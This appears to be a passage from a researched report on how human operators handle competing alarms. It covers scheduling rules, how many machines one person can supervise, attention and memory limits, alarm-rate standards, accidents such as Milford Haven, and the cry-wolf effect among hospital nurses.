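| Alarm | Minutes needed | Due at minute | Finished, earliest deadline first | Finished, Moore–Hodgson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 (late) | 37 (late) |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 14 (late) | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 6 | 8 | 25 | 28 (late) | 45 (late) |
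| 7 | 7 | 28 | 35 (late) | 21 |
| 8 | 10 | 35 | 45 (late) | 31 |

With earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the operator misses five alarm deadlines, the worst by ten minutes. With Moore–Hodgson, the operator misses only two, but by 28 and 20 minutes.

The algorithm removed alarm 3 because it would take a long time to handle, but that alarm might be the fire. The calculation doesn't include the harm caused by a late response, and the operator can't infer that harm from the deadline. Buttazzo gives the example of a chemical plant whose computer checks a temperature every ten seconds and updates a clock on the screen every second. Updating the clock is always more urgent than checking the temperature, even though it is never more important.

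A scheduler can weight each job by importance and minimize the total weight of the late jobs. This problem is harder, and *Algorithms for Scheduling a Single Machine* approaches it with branch and bound, a search that discards groups of schedules once it has shown that they cannot contain the best one. Moore and Hodgson's quick rule still works with weights when a shorter job is never less important than a longer one. There is no reason to expect this in a control room, where a serious fault may well take longer to deal with than a trivial one.

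### What the operator would have to know

Both rules require deadlines, and Moore–Hodgson also requires the handling time of every job in advance. An operator seldom knows the handling times, because much of each one goes into diagnosis, and how long that takes depends on what is wrong, which she doesn't know until she has finished. The diesel operator needed a minute to rule out a faulty sensor, but she might have needed ten if the sensor had been faulty.

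The operator also doesn't know what will sound next, and Buttazzo gives an example of why this matters. One alarm needs ten minutes and is due at minute 11, and another needs six and is due at minute 7, so she can meet only one of the two deadlines. Each alarm handled on time earns one point for every minute it needs. She has to choose at minute 0, but the best choice depends on when a third alarm sounds, which will need six minutes and be due seven minutes after it sounds. If it sounds by minute 4, she should handle the ten-minute alarm and miss the others. If it sounds between minutes 5 and 8, she should skip the long alarm and handle the two short ones. If it sounds at minute 9 or later, she should handle the long alarm and then the new one.

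Baruah and colleagues, whose theorem Buttazzo reproduces, proved that when the load exceeds 2 and each task's value equals its length, no rule that works without knowledge of future tasks can guarantee more than a quarter of the value achievable with perfect foresight. This is a worst case, in which an imaginary opponent chooses each new task to defeat the rule. Ordinary alarm floods are less adverse, and those that follow from a known fault are partly predictable, so engineers can work out a good order of response in advance.

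Scheduling theorems also usually assume that a processor can switch tasks without losing time. A person who returns to an interrupted diagnosis needs time to recall where she was. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, and could not separate it in their data from the time people spent on the problem itself. An operator who always switches to the most urgent alarm loses this time at every switch, so she may do better to finish what she has started.

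### How many machines one person can supervise

The same arithmetic decides how many robots, drones or vehicles a company may assign to one person. The usual measure is *fan-out*, the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively. It depends on the neglect time, NT, for which a machine performs acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, IT, which the person needs to bring it back to an acceptable state:

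fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a machine can run alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help five others while it runs, so one operator can handle six machines (a fan-out of six). This is an ideal figure that would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

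Olsen and Wood, who developed the idea, had people direct simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), returns diminished after about eight robots, and Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drone fleets, used a version of the measure to choose the fleet sizes for its study. In pilot trials, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds on average. Replanning its route took about 51 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38.

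Cummings and Mitchell objected that fan-out leaves out the time machines spend waiting. They identified three kinds of wait. A machine waits while the operator works out what to do about it, while it queues behind other machines, and while the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They counted the time spent working out a solution as part of IT and added the other two as a waiting time, WT:

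fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In the example above, an average wait of two minutes would cut the fan-out from 6 to 3.5.

To measure the waits, researchers asked 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person flew two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each group of three people used different software, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

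Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while the operator solved a problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had failed to notice a problem. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) in the busier session by 36% with the most automated software and by as much as 67% with other versions. The worst-performing group had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to relieve them. These operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Most of the queueing in this group came late in the session, in a few large queues that formed when several difficult changes of plan coincided.

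Each group had only three people, so the percentages are only a rough guide, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. Still, the unnoticed waits were large enough to be a reason for caution about queueing formulas, which assume that the operator turns to the next alarm as soon as she is free.

### When the machines ask together

The wait depends on how many machines the person is already handling, so adding an average wait does not account for simultaneous requests. An average measured with four drones does not apply to eight. Cummings and Mitchell also assumed independent vehicles, as did Crandall and Cummings (2007) in related work on robot teams.

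The six machines in the earlier example each run for ten minutes and then need two minutes of help. A fan-out of six works only if they stop one at a time, each needing help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If fog or a lost radio link stops all six at once, neglect time has no effect, and the last machine is running again at minute 12, as in the batch of alarms. The number of machines the operator can help in time is the response window divided by the interaction time, rounded down. Here that is five for a ten-minute window and one for a three-minute window.

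Better automation can therefore make the peak worse. If engineers improve the machines until they run for ten hours between requests, the fan-out rises from 6 to 301, and a company may be tempted to assign 300 machines to one person. After a failure that affects them all, the operator can still help only five within ten minutes. One foreseeable cause is loss of GPS, which could affect every drone in the area and was one reason the *FleetScape* pilots took manual control.

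In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide between one and four simulated vehicles through road works. All the requests arrived at once, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. Colley and colleagues concluded that handling several requests at once was feasible "with degraded performance". They stopped at four because pilot tests showed that four were already highly demanding.

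The interface mattered because it changed the interaction time. At the default zoom, drawing a vehicle's path by hand took at least ten inputs, while choosing among paths suggested by the software took three. With four vehicles, that meant an input every 3 seconds when drawing and every 10 seconds when choosing. Participants resolved the fewest requests when drawing by hand. They were not trained operators, and the simulation had no communication delay, so the results don't show how many vehicles an operator could safely handle in a real control centre.

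A low average workload does not rule out several requests arriving at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) describes a method for training robots with occasional human help, and estimates that one person overseeing ten of them would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". In the busiest task, each robot needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes. If each robot needed that help in a single request and all ten requests arrived together, the last robot would be running again after seven minutes. The paper proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing any that are waiting, but does not test this. A seven-minute delay does little harm to a robot that can safely pause, but it matters more for a car stopped in a live traffic lane. During a power cut in San Francisco in December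 2025, driverless taxis sent requests for help faster than staff could answer them.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates how many remote operators the US would need if automated vehicles did all its driving. He uses a queueing formula for call centres, which extends the single-server queue to many servers but still assumes independent calls. If each vehicle needed five minutes of help once in 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts would be enough. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency stopped them all, there would be nearly eight stopped vehicles for every remote operator in the country, including those off duty.

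The 397 hours come from Waymo's 2018 test driving in California and measure how often the automation disengaged, not how often a vehicle requested remote help. But more reliable vehicles would not close the gap. If each vehicle needed help half as often, the formula would give roughly half as many operators, and the same 147,000 vehicles would be waiting in Boston.

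## What competing alarms do to attention and memory

Queueing formulas leave out the problems that an operator overlooks, although these caused the longest waits in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. Psychologists have measured several ways that one demand interferes with another, but mostly in laboratory tasks that take a second or two. Some of these effects are too small to matter in a ten-minute window, while others can use up all of it.

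### Where the time goes in one response

To find out how long each stage of a response takes, Stanton and Baber (2008), in *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, compared 13 papers on aviation, nuclear power and process control:

| Stage | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Acknowledging it | 1 second | 7 seconds |
| Assessing it | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
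| Investigating the cause | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Correcting the fault | 7 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Total | 17 seconds | 90 seconds |

Most of these figures come from subtracting the times for earlier stages, which were often measured in different experiments, so each row is approximate. Noticing and acknowledging an alarm take only about a tenth of the total time, so another alarm is most likely to arrive while the operator is investigating or correcting the first.

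Stanton and Baber wanted to judge one signaller's response before the train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal and hit a high-speed train 21 seconds after the signaller's first alarm, killing 31 people. The signaller took 18 seconds to respond. The public inquiry criticized the delay but accepted that a faster response could not have prevented the crash. The table's minimum is 17 seconds, and a separate model of the signaller's individual glances, decisions and hand movements gave 19. In that model, pressing the acknowledge key added no time because he could do it while doing something slower.

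A second alarm may even have helped him. In every earlier case he had dealt with, the train had stopped in the safety zone just beyond the signal. He told the inquiry that he had watched the screen expecting this one to stop too. Seven seconds after the first alarm, another showed that the train had entered the next section of track. Stanton and Baber think he probably changed his diagnosis at that point. Alarms with a common cause can compete for attention, but one can also help an operator interpret another.

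### Alarms that nobody hears

A person concentrating on a display can fail to hear a clearly audible sound, which psychologists call *inattentional deafness*. Macdonald and Lavie (2011) showed people a cross on a screen. Some judged the colour of its lines, which was easy, and others judged which line was slightly longer, which was harder. On the last trial, a tone sounded along with the cross. Up to 79% of the people doing the harder task did not notice it, significantly more than in the easier task.

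Unlike operators, who know that alarms will sound, these people had no reason to expect a tone. That objection applies less to the pilots whom Dehais and colleagues (2014) studied in a flight simulator. Some of them failed to notice a landing-gear warning while landing in difficult winds.

An operator can recover from a missed sound if the alarm repeats or leaves a message on the screen. But in an alarm flood, she may hear the sound and learn little from it. The signaller's workstation at Ladbroke Grove used the same "tweet" for all four categories of alarm, so he had to search a list each time to find out what it meant.

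### Staying with the first problem

An operator may concentrate on one issue so closely that she ignores alarms from elsewhere, which Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) calls attention tunnelling. Moray and Rotenberg (1989) recorded the eye movements of people running a simulated industrial plant. Participants tended to deal with faults one at a time and were slow to deal with a new fault while already working on one.

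The best-known accident of this kind is the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in Florida in 1972. While the crew were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on, the aircraft began a slow descent, and nobody responded to the chime that warned of the lost altitude. The crash killed 101 people. The landing gear was down, and the light had burned out. An accident like this cannot show whether the crew failed to hear the chime or heard it and carried on, which is why the experiments are useful.

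Staying with one problem is often sensible, since returning to an interrupted diagnosis takes extra time. But the operator may stop checking for more urgent ones.

People can also fail by spreading their attention too widely. In a simulator experiment at the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that none managed it. With so many alarms sounding, they felt compelled to deal with the others as well. A rule that tells operators which alarm matters most may fail even when they know the rule.

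### Two decisions in quick succession

When two signals arrive almost together, people respond to the second more slowly than they would if it came alone. Psychologists call the delay the *psychological refractory period*. In the standard experiment, a person might press one key for a high or low tone and another for a letter on a screen, with the two signals between a twentieth of a second and a full second apart. The review *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) attributes the delay to a bottleneck in decision-making. People can perceive one signal while deciding about another, but they can make only one decision at a time.

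If each response consists of perceiving (A), deciding (B) and acting (C), and the second signal comes s seconds after the first, the second response takes

max(A₁ + B₁ − s, A₂) + B₂ + C₂

The first term is the time until the second decision can begin, which is when the first decision ends or when the person has perceived the second signal, whichever is later. Suppose perceiving and acting each take 0.1 seconds and deciding takes 0.3. Without a first signal, the second response would take 0.5 seconds. If the second signal arrives 0.1 seconds after the first, the second response takes 0.7 seconds. If the gap is 0.3 seconds or more, there is no delay.

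Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006) had people brake in a driving simulator while also doing a simple task, and found that they braked later when the signals for the two tasks came close together. At 100 kilometres an hour, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds more than five metres to the stopping distance. In a control room where operators have ten minutes to respond, the same delay is negligible.

The bottleneck becomes important if it also applies to longer decisions. An operator who needs a minute to diagnose one alarm would then start diagnosing the next a minute late, and the refractory period would amount to the queue that Cummings and Mitchell described. The laboratory results make this plausible but don't prove it, because a long diagnosis includes pauses, such as waiting for a temperature to settle, when the operator can think about something else.

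### Interrupted and postponed tasks

Changing tasks takes time even when no other task is waiting. Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people pairs of characters and had them switch every second trial between classifying a letter as a vowel or consonant and classifying a digit as odd or even. People responded more slowly on the trials where the task changed, typically by a few tenths of a second. Time to prepare reduced this delay but did not remove it. An operator who switches 20 times in ten minutes would lose only a few seconds this way.

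Losing one's place is more serious. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) taught people a repeating sequence of seven steps and interrupted them with a short typing task. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Similarly, an operator who acknowledges another alarm halfway through a shutdown procedure may repeat a step, which usually only wastes time, or skip one, in which case the shutdown may fail. Unlike the participants, she may have a written checklist to help her find her place.

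An operator who puts off an alarm also has to rely on *prospective memory*, the ability to remember to do something later, to come back to it. Dodhia and Dismukes (2009) interrupted people who were answering sets of questions with a different set. They had instructions to return to the interrupted set afterwards, but often forgot. A pause of a few seconds before the interruption, or a message when it ended, helped them remember. In a control room, the next alarm may arrive before the operator gets that pause.

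Amazu and colleagues saw similar lapses in the Torino and Dublin experiment. Some participants forgot to acknowledge the critical alarm, although they had practised doing so, and some skipped steps that an AI adviser had recommended. One participant meant to close a window on the screen but pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same shade of blue. These observations had no comparison group, so the other alarms may not have caused the lapses. But they suggest that operators can fail in ways other than responding late.

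### What happens as the alarm rate rises

In two studies, researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) increased the number of alarms in steps to see when operators fell behind. The Center for Operator Performance, a group of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned the studies.

The first study, Uhack's (2010) *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, had 39 engineering and construction students run a pipeline simulator through ten short scenarios. Five scenarios listed alarms in order of arrival and five grouped them by priority, at rates of one, two, five, ten or twenty alarms in ten minutes. Response times stayed about the same up to ten alarms but rose significantly at twenty, where Uhack found a severe drop in performance. The students responded faster when the display grouped alarms by priority.

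The second study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long runs, with rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. It measured how quickly they acknowledged each alarm and how quickly and accurately they responded. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30 alarms. They were slightly shorter on average with the grouped display, but that difference was not statistically significant.

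The change from 25 to 30 alarms in ten minutes fits the arithmetic of a queue. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, written by two people involved in the research, reports that operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms in ten minutes leave 20 seconds for each. At 19 seconds per alarm, the operators could just have kept up, but at 26 they could clear only about 138 of the 180 alarms that arrive in an hour. A queue did form at 30, because the operators had to spend more time assessing new alarms. Handling time increased with the load, as in Savla and Frazzoli's queueing model, but if the 26 seconds include some waiting, the true handling time rose by less.

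The operators responded to high- and medium-priority alarms in about the same time at every alarm rate, but they did this by spending less time on low-priority alarms. The students had done something similar at twenty alarms. Overload therefore delayed responses to the alarms that the simulator marked as low priority. Neither study tested what would have happened if those priorities had been wrong.

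The professionals also repeated part of the students' experiment, using the same simulation. The two groups were about equally fast at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at twenty. Experiments with students can therefore overstate how dangerous a moderate flood would be for trained staff, and a test under light load would not reveal the difference.

The two studies are otherwise hard to compare. A third of the students' alarms were high priority, against 5% in the professionals' main runs, so a student at ten alarms had about three urgent ones and a professional at thirty had one or two. Both groups only had to respond to alarms. According to the article, real operators also have to monitor the plant, adjust it and talk to people, so the LSU results are upper limits.

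### Where ten alarms in ten minutes comes from

By the usual definition, an alarm flood starts when one operator receives ten alarms in ten minutes. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives this figure as an example and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. The ten-alarm figure comes from Publication 191, first issued in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body. ISA adopted similar values in its alarm standard, ISA-18.2.

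EEMUA's guide followed a survey by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes in the control rooms it studied. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces the guide's categories for the ten minutes after a major upset. Fewer than ten alarms "should be manageable", though perhaps not if several need a complex response. Between 20 and 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 are likely to make operators abandon the alarm system. The guide had no category for 10 to 20, so Reising and Montgomery's team added one, "possibly hard to cope with". The original threshold was therefore less precise than the later definition suggests.

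Experimental support for the figure of roughly one alarm a minute came after plants began to question it. In a 2004 study, Reising, Downs and Bayn used video recordings of operators training on realistic simulators to time what they did. They estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds on average. Other research had suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly one a minute.

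That calculation depends heavily on the handling time. It would allow 18 to 25 alarms in ten minutes at the LSU professionals' 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, but only four at the two minutes assumed in the earlier queueing examples. Stanton and Baber's range of 17 to 90 seconds gives between five and 28 alarms. Ten is a reasonable figure for typical alarms, but those in a particular control room may take more or less time to handle.

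The LSU results do not show a sudden change at ten either. The students' performance worsened somewhere between ten and twenty, and the professionals fell behind at thirty. The journal version of the student study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the highest rate at which the students still performed well. The Chemical Processing article calls the EEMUA and ISA figures conservative, which is fair for simple alarms and an operator with no other work.

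Even at ten alarms per ten minutes, an operator can miss her deadlines. If alarms arrive at random and take 49 seconds each to handle on average, the single-server queueing formula gives a mean time from arrival to completion of about four and a half minutes, and she would miss the ten-minute deadline for about 11% of alarms. That figure is a long-run average for independent alarms, so it could be lower or higher in a brief flood from a single fault.

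The alarm count also depends on when the counting period starts. If twelve alarms sound in four minutes, six before the hour and six after, a log divided into fixed ten-minute blocks records six alarms in each block and no flood.

Few plants have met the limit in practice. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles in refineries and chemical plants. In an average month the rate was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, but only two consoles stayed at or below 20 alarms in every ten-minute period, and 24 exceeded 100 at least once. The two best may not have had an upset during the study. The 37 consoles were also probably better than average, because companies had data more readily available for their better ones. Alarm rates often exceed the threshold without an accident, so the threshold by itself is a poor predictor of disaster, but the lack of an accident doesn't show that operators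 responded to every alarm in time.

### Alarm count and the difficulty of the fault

If overload causes missed deadlines, people who get more alarms should fail more often, and the Torino and Dublin experiment seems to confirm this. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. They trained for an hour and then dealt with three faults: a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen valve, and a failed temperature controller that could make the reactor overheat. Only the third set off an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a worker in the plant could repair the cooling system.

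*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used the simulator's logs from 87 of these people to predict who would fail. The number of alarms was the best predictor in one of its two statistical models and the second best, after the scenario, in the other. How quickly participants first switched to manual control did not help predict failure in either model. The best-fitting model estimated the chance of success at 98 or 99% for the first fault, 69 to 91% for the second and 22 to 52% with the flood, depending on the support participants had.

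These figures do not show that the flood caused the failures. The flood occurred only with the hardest fault, which participants could not repair from the control room. Failing also produces alarms, because more go off as the reactor gets hotter. In the flood scenario, the researchers defined failure as setting off the reactor's highest temperature alarm, so everyone who failed added at least one alarm to the count.

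A comparison within the flood scenario avoids some of these problems. One group saw alarms in white, and another saw them coloured by priority. The number of alarms did not differ significantly between the groups, but the group with coloured alarms failed less often (p = 0.034). Some participants without the colours followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm was critical. This suggests that finding the important alarm was harder than getting through all of them. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably reach that level by chance. Their two models also gave different results for which form of support worked best during the flood.

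When the researchers added participants' own ratings of their workload and their understanding of the situation, the alarm count was no longer a predictor in the model. Participants who felt they understood the situation were much less likely to fail. This fits the idea that a flood of alarms does harm by preventing people from understanding what is wrong, though knowing they had failed may also have led some participants to rate their understanding lower.

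The Halden Reactor Project in Norway has stronger evidence on the difficulty of the fault, because it tested professional nuclear crews. It ran simulator trials for an international comparison of methods for predicting human error, and the NRC published the results. Fourteen crews dealt with a burst tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Each crew had to identify and isolate the leaking generator.

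In the simple version, radiation readings pointed to the leak, and 13 of the 14 crews met the 20-minute limit. The other was less than two minutes late. In the complicated version, a steam pipe broke first, and the automatic response to the break left the crews without the radiation readings. They had 25 minutes, five more than in the simple version, but seven of the 14 crews missed the limit, and the slowest took about 45 minutes. The missing readings made the leak harder to diagnose, but the broken pipe also gave the crews another event to deal with, so this comparison does not completely separate the effect of a harder diagnosis from that of a heavier workload.

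Another task in the same trials comes closer to doing so. Late in the complicated version, a relief valve stuck partly open, and the crew had five minutes to close a second valve behind it. For seven crews, the relief valve's indicator wrongly showed that it had closed, and all seven missed the limit. For the other seven, the indicator showed it as open, and all seven met the limit. Both groups had the same time limit, fault and preceding events. They differed only in the false reading, which was much like the one that misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

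Giving people more time does not necessarily make their diagnosis more accurate. *Quantifying the effectiveness of an alarm management system through human factors studies* reports an experiment with software that predicted when critical alarms would sound. People who used it reached a diagnosis sooner, but they identified the underlying cause no more accurately. Operators can use the extra minutes to act if they understand the fault, but otherwise they may only act on a wrong diagnosis sooner.

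The number of alarms seems to indicate how busy operators are, but only roughly. Amazu and colleagues cite work by Braarud at a Halden facility that used operating data and speech to classify crews' workload. The number of alarms was among the most informative measures, but the best methods classified crew workload correctly only 61% of the time. Alarm counts are an even poorer guide to whether the crew has understood the fault.

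### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

The HSE's 1997 report on the explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales describes operators who had both too many alarms and a false reading. Lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil, and the storm disturbed several other units, including the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of the cracker's vessels had closed, but the control system showed it as open.

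Liquid kept entering the vessel, and the pressure rose until relief valves released hydrocarbons into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A drum there was meant to catch liquid before it reached the flare. The drum overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe that corrosion had weakened. The pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1:23 p.m., roughly five hours after the trouble began. The explosion injured 26 people but killed nobody.

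In the last eleven minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to recognize, acknowledge and act on, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms equally and matched the LSU professionals' pace of 26 seconds per alarm, they would have needed an hour. Priority labels gave them little help in deciding which alarms to set aside, because 87% of the alarms in the system were high priority. The LSU operators could put the urgent alarms first because only one in twenty was labeled urgent.

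The operators at Milford Haven certainly had more alarms than they could handle, but it is less clear that this caused the explosion. The alarm for a high liquid level in the flare drum had sounded about 25 minutes before the explosion, so the operators had already missed it when the last eleven minutes began. They had also worked for hours with an incorrect valve position and with displays that gave them no overview of the process. The HSE criticized both the attempt to keep running a unit that should have been shut down and an earlier modification to the flare drum's pumping system that nobody had properly assessed.

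Without the flood of alarms, the operators would still have seen a closed valve marked as open, but they would have had a much better chance of noticing the drum alarm. They could then have shut the unit down, even without knowing the valve was closed.

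## Why false alarms delay the response to true ones

The operators at Milford Haven had more alarms than they could answer. False alarms can also slow an operator who has plenty of time, because she comes to think the next alarm is probably false. The danger depends on whether she can tell true alarms from false ones before she responds.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous events and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 cases there are 100 dangerous ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 4,995 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are true.

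That share is the detector's *positive predictive value*. If s is the share of events it catches, f the share of normal cases in which it gives a false alarm, and b the share of cases that are dangerous, then

positive predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Catching every event instead of 95% of them would still leave the value at about 2%. Fewer false alarms or more dangerous cases would raise it much further:

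| Dangerous cases per 1,000 | False alarms in normal cases | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 10 | 5% | 16% |
| 100 | 5% | 68% |

The same detector can therefore be right most of the time among very sick patients and wrong nearly every time among healthier ones.

### When a slow response is reasonable

An operator who hears an alarm usually has to put something else down to answer it. Suppose the interruption costs c, and finishing her current task first would cause harm H if the alarm is true and none if it is false. If p is the chance that the alarm is true, she should interrupt her task when

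p × H > c

With the detector above, H has to be about 54 times c. Many alarms fall short of that ratio, so an operator who finishes her current task first may be using her time well. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found this tradeoff in student pilots who kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching for traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with fewer alerts and flew better.

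An operator who applies the same delay to every alarm can respond too late to the true ones. Suppose the detector monitors diesel engines that fail three minutes after losing their cooling water, and she always spends four minutes finishing her task before responding. Her delay does no harm in the 4,995 false alarms, but she loses an engine in each of the 95 true ones. She may not learn this soon, because there is a 39% chance that 50 alarms in a row will all be false. Under the formula, she should respond at once because H is very large for an engine, but the formula requires a separate H for each kind of alarm. She can't apply it if she has learned only that alarms are usually false, because that gives her an estimate of p but not of H.

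### Crying wolf, compliance and reliance

After many false alarms, people stop responding to some true ones and are slower when they do respond. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people respond to alarms of varying reliability. About 90% of participants responded roughly as often as they expected alarms to be true, a pattern called *probability matching*. Most of the rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

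If operators can't tell true alarms from false ones, matching is a poor strategy. An operator who answers a random 2% of the alarms in the example reaches about two of the 95 true ones. She should answer every alarm if doing so is worth the interruption, and none if it isn't. But an operator who can tell the alarms apart could also answer 2% and reach all 95, so the response rate alone doesn't show whether an operator is answering at random or picking out the true alarms.

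Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is not acting while it is silent. For example, a cockpit light might warn of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heat when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not checking for ice while it is off.

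An alarm and its silence deserve different degrees of trust. In the example, an alarm is true only 2% of the time, but when the detector is silent, the chance of a dangerous event is about one in 19,000. An operator could reasonably ignore most alarms and still trust the silence. Lowering an alarm's threshold to catch more events makes the silence more trustworthy and the alarm less so. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced people's reliance on silence as well as their compliance with alarms, which suggests that people who stop believing an alarm may come to distrust the whole system.

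### What slows nurses down

Most of the field evidence comes from hospitals, where monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Half the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward.

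Reviewers watched the recordings and judged 5,070 alarms. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly reported the child's condition and either led or should have led staff to intervene or consult a colleague at the bedside. Among alarms about a child's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward were nonactionable. Many of these were accurate. On the ward, 39% of the alarms correctly reported the child's condition, so a more accurate sensor would have removed only some of the unnecessary alarms.

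The researchers then counted the nonactionable alarms each patient had produced in the previous two hours, and timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in after the next potentially critical alarm. They used only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, which left 647:

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, half answered within | Intensive care, three-quarters answered within | Ward, half answered within | Ward, three-quarters answered within |
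|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, responses slowed across the whole distribution. On the ward, the median was shortest after 80 or more nonactionable alarms, but a quarter of the responses took almost an hour or longer. A hospital that monitored only its median response time would have missed the delay on the ward. The groups with the most alarms were small, with 27 responses in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so a few patients could have strongly influenced the result.

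The pattern fits the cry-wolf effect, but an observational study like this cannot show that the false alarms caused the delay. A nurse may be slow because she is busy with another patient, or because she has just checked the child and knows why the monitor keeps sounding. Delay could also cause false alarms, since a loose sensor keeps producing them until someone fixes it. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. They also classed alarms as potentially critical by type alone, and most of those alarms needed no action. Slower responses to them therefore don't show whether nurses were slow to reach children in danger.

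The same group's second study was larger and gave a different answer. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarizes it: the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or one in 235. This time the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other things did:

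| Condition | Median response, condition present | Median response, condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Family in the room | 11.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

Nurses assigned to a single patient took 3.5 minutes to respond to alarms, compared with 10.6 minutes for nurses with more than two patients. Most of these differences make sense if nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to be true and how much harm a delay would do. For example, a parent at the bedside can call for help, and a child who has already needed help once is more likely to need it again. The researchers proposed that nurses make these judgments quickly and intuitively.

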